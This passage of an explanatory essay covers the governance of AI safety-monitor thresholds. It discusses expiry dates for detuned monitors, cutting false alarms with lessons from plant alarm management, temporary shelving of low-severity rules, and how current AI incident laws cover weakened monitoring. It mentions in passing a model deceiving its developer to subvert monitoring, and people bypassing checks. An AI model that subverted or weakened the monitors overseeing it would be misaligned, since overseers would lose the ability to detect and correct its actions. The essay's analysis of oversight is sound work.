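The owner also records the reason, the old and new settings, the test results and the expiry date. The owner sends this entry to everyone who relies on the monitor, such as the staff responsible for customer data, so that they know about the detuning. If the engineers had not finished in time, the team would have needed a new approval with fresh tests, as Mosaic's staff do after seven days.

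Automatically returning a monitor to its old setting matters most when people are busy. On Guam, someone had to remember the warnings and act to restore them, whereas with an expiry date, someone has to act to keep the monitor weak.

### Removing the reason to detune

Change control does nothing about the 200 interruptions that led to the complaint. The remedy is to remove the nuisance alarms. According to AIChE's article, ignoring such alarms is rational because each response takes time from other important work, so training or discipline can't stop people from doing it.

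Plants usually start with the sources that produce the most alarms. According to Siemens, 10 to 20 sources often produce most of a plant's alarms, sometimes as many as 80%. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) recommends repairing these first and reviewing every alarm only if that isn't enough. It also suggests replaying the past month's or year's alarms to estimate how much a proposed change would help.

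An AI company could rank its false alarms by rule, tool and type of task. If ten sources produced 80% of the example monitor's 5,000 daily false alarms, fixing five of those sources could remove about 2,000 alarms a day without changing the threshold. More information often helps too, for example when users state exactly what an agent may touch. A second, slower check on flagged actions can remove many more false alarms, though in Claude Code it also raised the miss rate.

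Companies can also make each false alarm less disruptive. At one minute each, 5,000 false alarms a day take up 83 hours. If clearer messages and one-click appeals cut the time per alarm to ten seconds, the daily total would fall to 14 hours with the same threshold and recall. In a chat service, falling back to a weaker model also reduces the disruption, since the user still gets an answer.

Making alarms quick to handle has its own risk, because a person who spends ten seconds on each one may not read it. Quick alarms work best when the monitor blocks the action anyway and the user only has to choose another route. If the user's decision is the only protection, speeding it up could lead to worse decisions.

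### A fast route for urgent requests

If every change needs a form and three signatures, people may stop asking for changes. Instead, they may approve prompts without reading them, or bypass the check, as Gusto's engineers did before the company adopted auto mode. The monitor would then catch very little, even though its official settings looked perfect.

Slow approval can also fail when approvers become careless. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* warns that people who issue permits can adopt a "seems OK to proceed" attitude under time pressure. An owner who gets 50 urgent requests a day may approve them as carelessly as programmers approve commands.

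Industrial plants have a faster option called shelving, which silences an alarm temporarily. A company could let any user silence a low-severity rule for two hours without permission, with the software logging the change and turning the rule back on afterwards. A programmer in a hurry would have little reason to write a permanent exception if a temporary one took a single click.

People should not be able to shelve rules against the worst harms. HSE similarly says that plant alarms protecting against major accidents need more documentation, training and testing than general ones. A coding agent's warning about a badly formatted file could be easy to shelve, but the agent should always need the owner's approval to delete a customer database.

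Users could keep a two-hour exception going for a whole working day with four clicks. To prevent this, the software could open a repair request for the rule's owner the third time users shelve the same rule in a week. A rule that people keep shelving is probably a bad rule, and the owner can identify it from the log. The IChemE Safety Centre includes shelved alarms among its measures of how well an alarm system works in normal conditions.

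Expiry dates create work too. If 200 programmers each had ten exceptions that lasted 14 days, about 140 would expire every day, and programmers could start renewing them without thinking. Exceptions that nobody has used recently can lapse. A harmless exception, such as one for a tool that tidies code, could last a year. Short limits make more sense for exceptions that remove real protection. CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* says that staff should re-evaluate even a bypass lasting many hours, in case conditions have changed.

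The evidence that a fast route prevents people from ignoring alarms is indirect. In Wiczorek and Zirk's experiment, people who could adjust their own threshold responded to more alarms but preferred high thresholds. Users with a fast route will therefore probably weaken the monitor quite often. The expiry date limits how long each change lasts, and the log shows how much protection the company is losing.

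### What AI rules require

Detailed guidance for AI monitors consists mostly of proposals. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends documenting tolerances for false alarms and missed detections, recalibrating thresholds on a schedule and after major changes such as a new model, and logging and validating each decision. Auditors should be able to inspect any rule that suppresses alerts, and no such rule should hide severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly. Companies should also keep a dated, tamper-evident record of changes to their safety layers.

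These guidelines would cover almost every form of detuning, but they have no legal force. The laws the same paper reviews mostly require companies to report incidents. Under California's SB 53, a developer of the most advanced models has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident. The EU AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for serious incidents, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

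Raising a threshold is not an incident under any of these definitions. SB 53's definition covers weakened monitoring that has not yet caused harm, but only if the model itself deceives its developer to subvert the monitoring, does so outside a test designed to elicit this, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Incident reporting can make a weakened monitor look like an improvement, because a company that learns of incidents only through the monitor will report fewer of them once the monitor is weakened. Companies do have other sources, though, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

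Requirements to publish safety plans come closer to covering a threshold change. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish any material change to it with a justification. A developer would have to publish a new threshold only if it materially changed what the framework describes. A company that never published a threshold or a miss rate could probably raise its threshold without telling the public.

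The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each model the chapter covers, and to keep it up to date. A company would have to update its report if a weaker monitor materially undermined the argument that the risks are acceptable. A small threshold change probably wouldn't require an update, even if it was the first of several.

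The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and its minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. If the standards require a dated log of threshold changes with both error rates, those auditors could compare it with the live settings. Without one, they would have to rely on the company's account of its changes.
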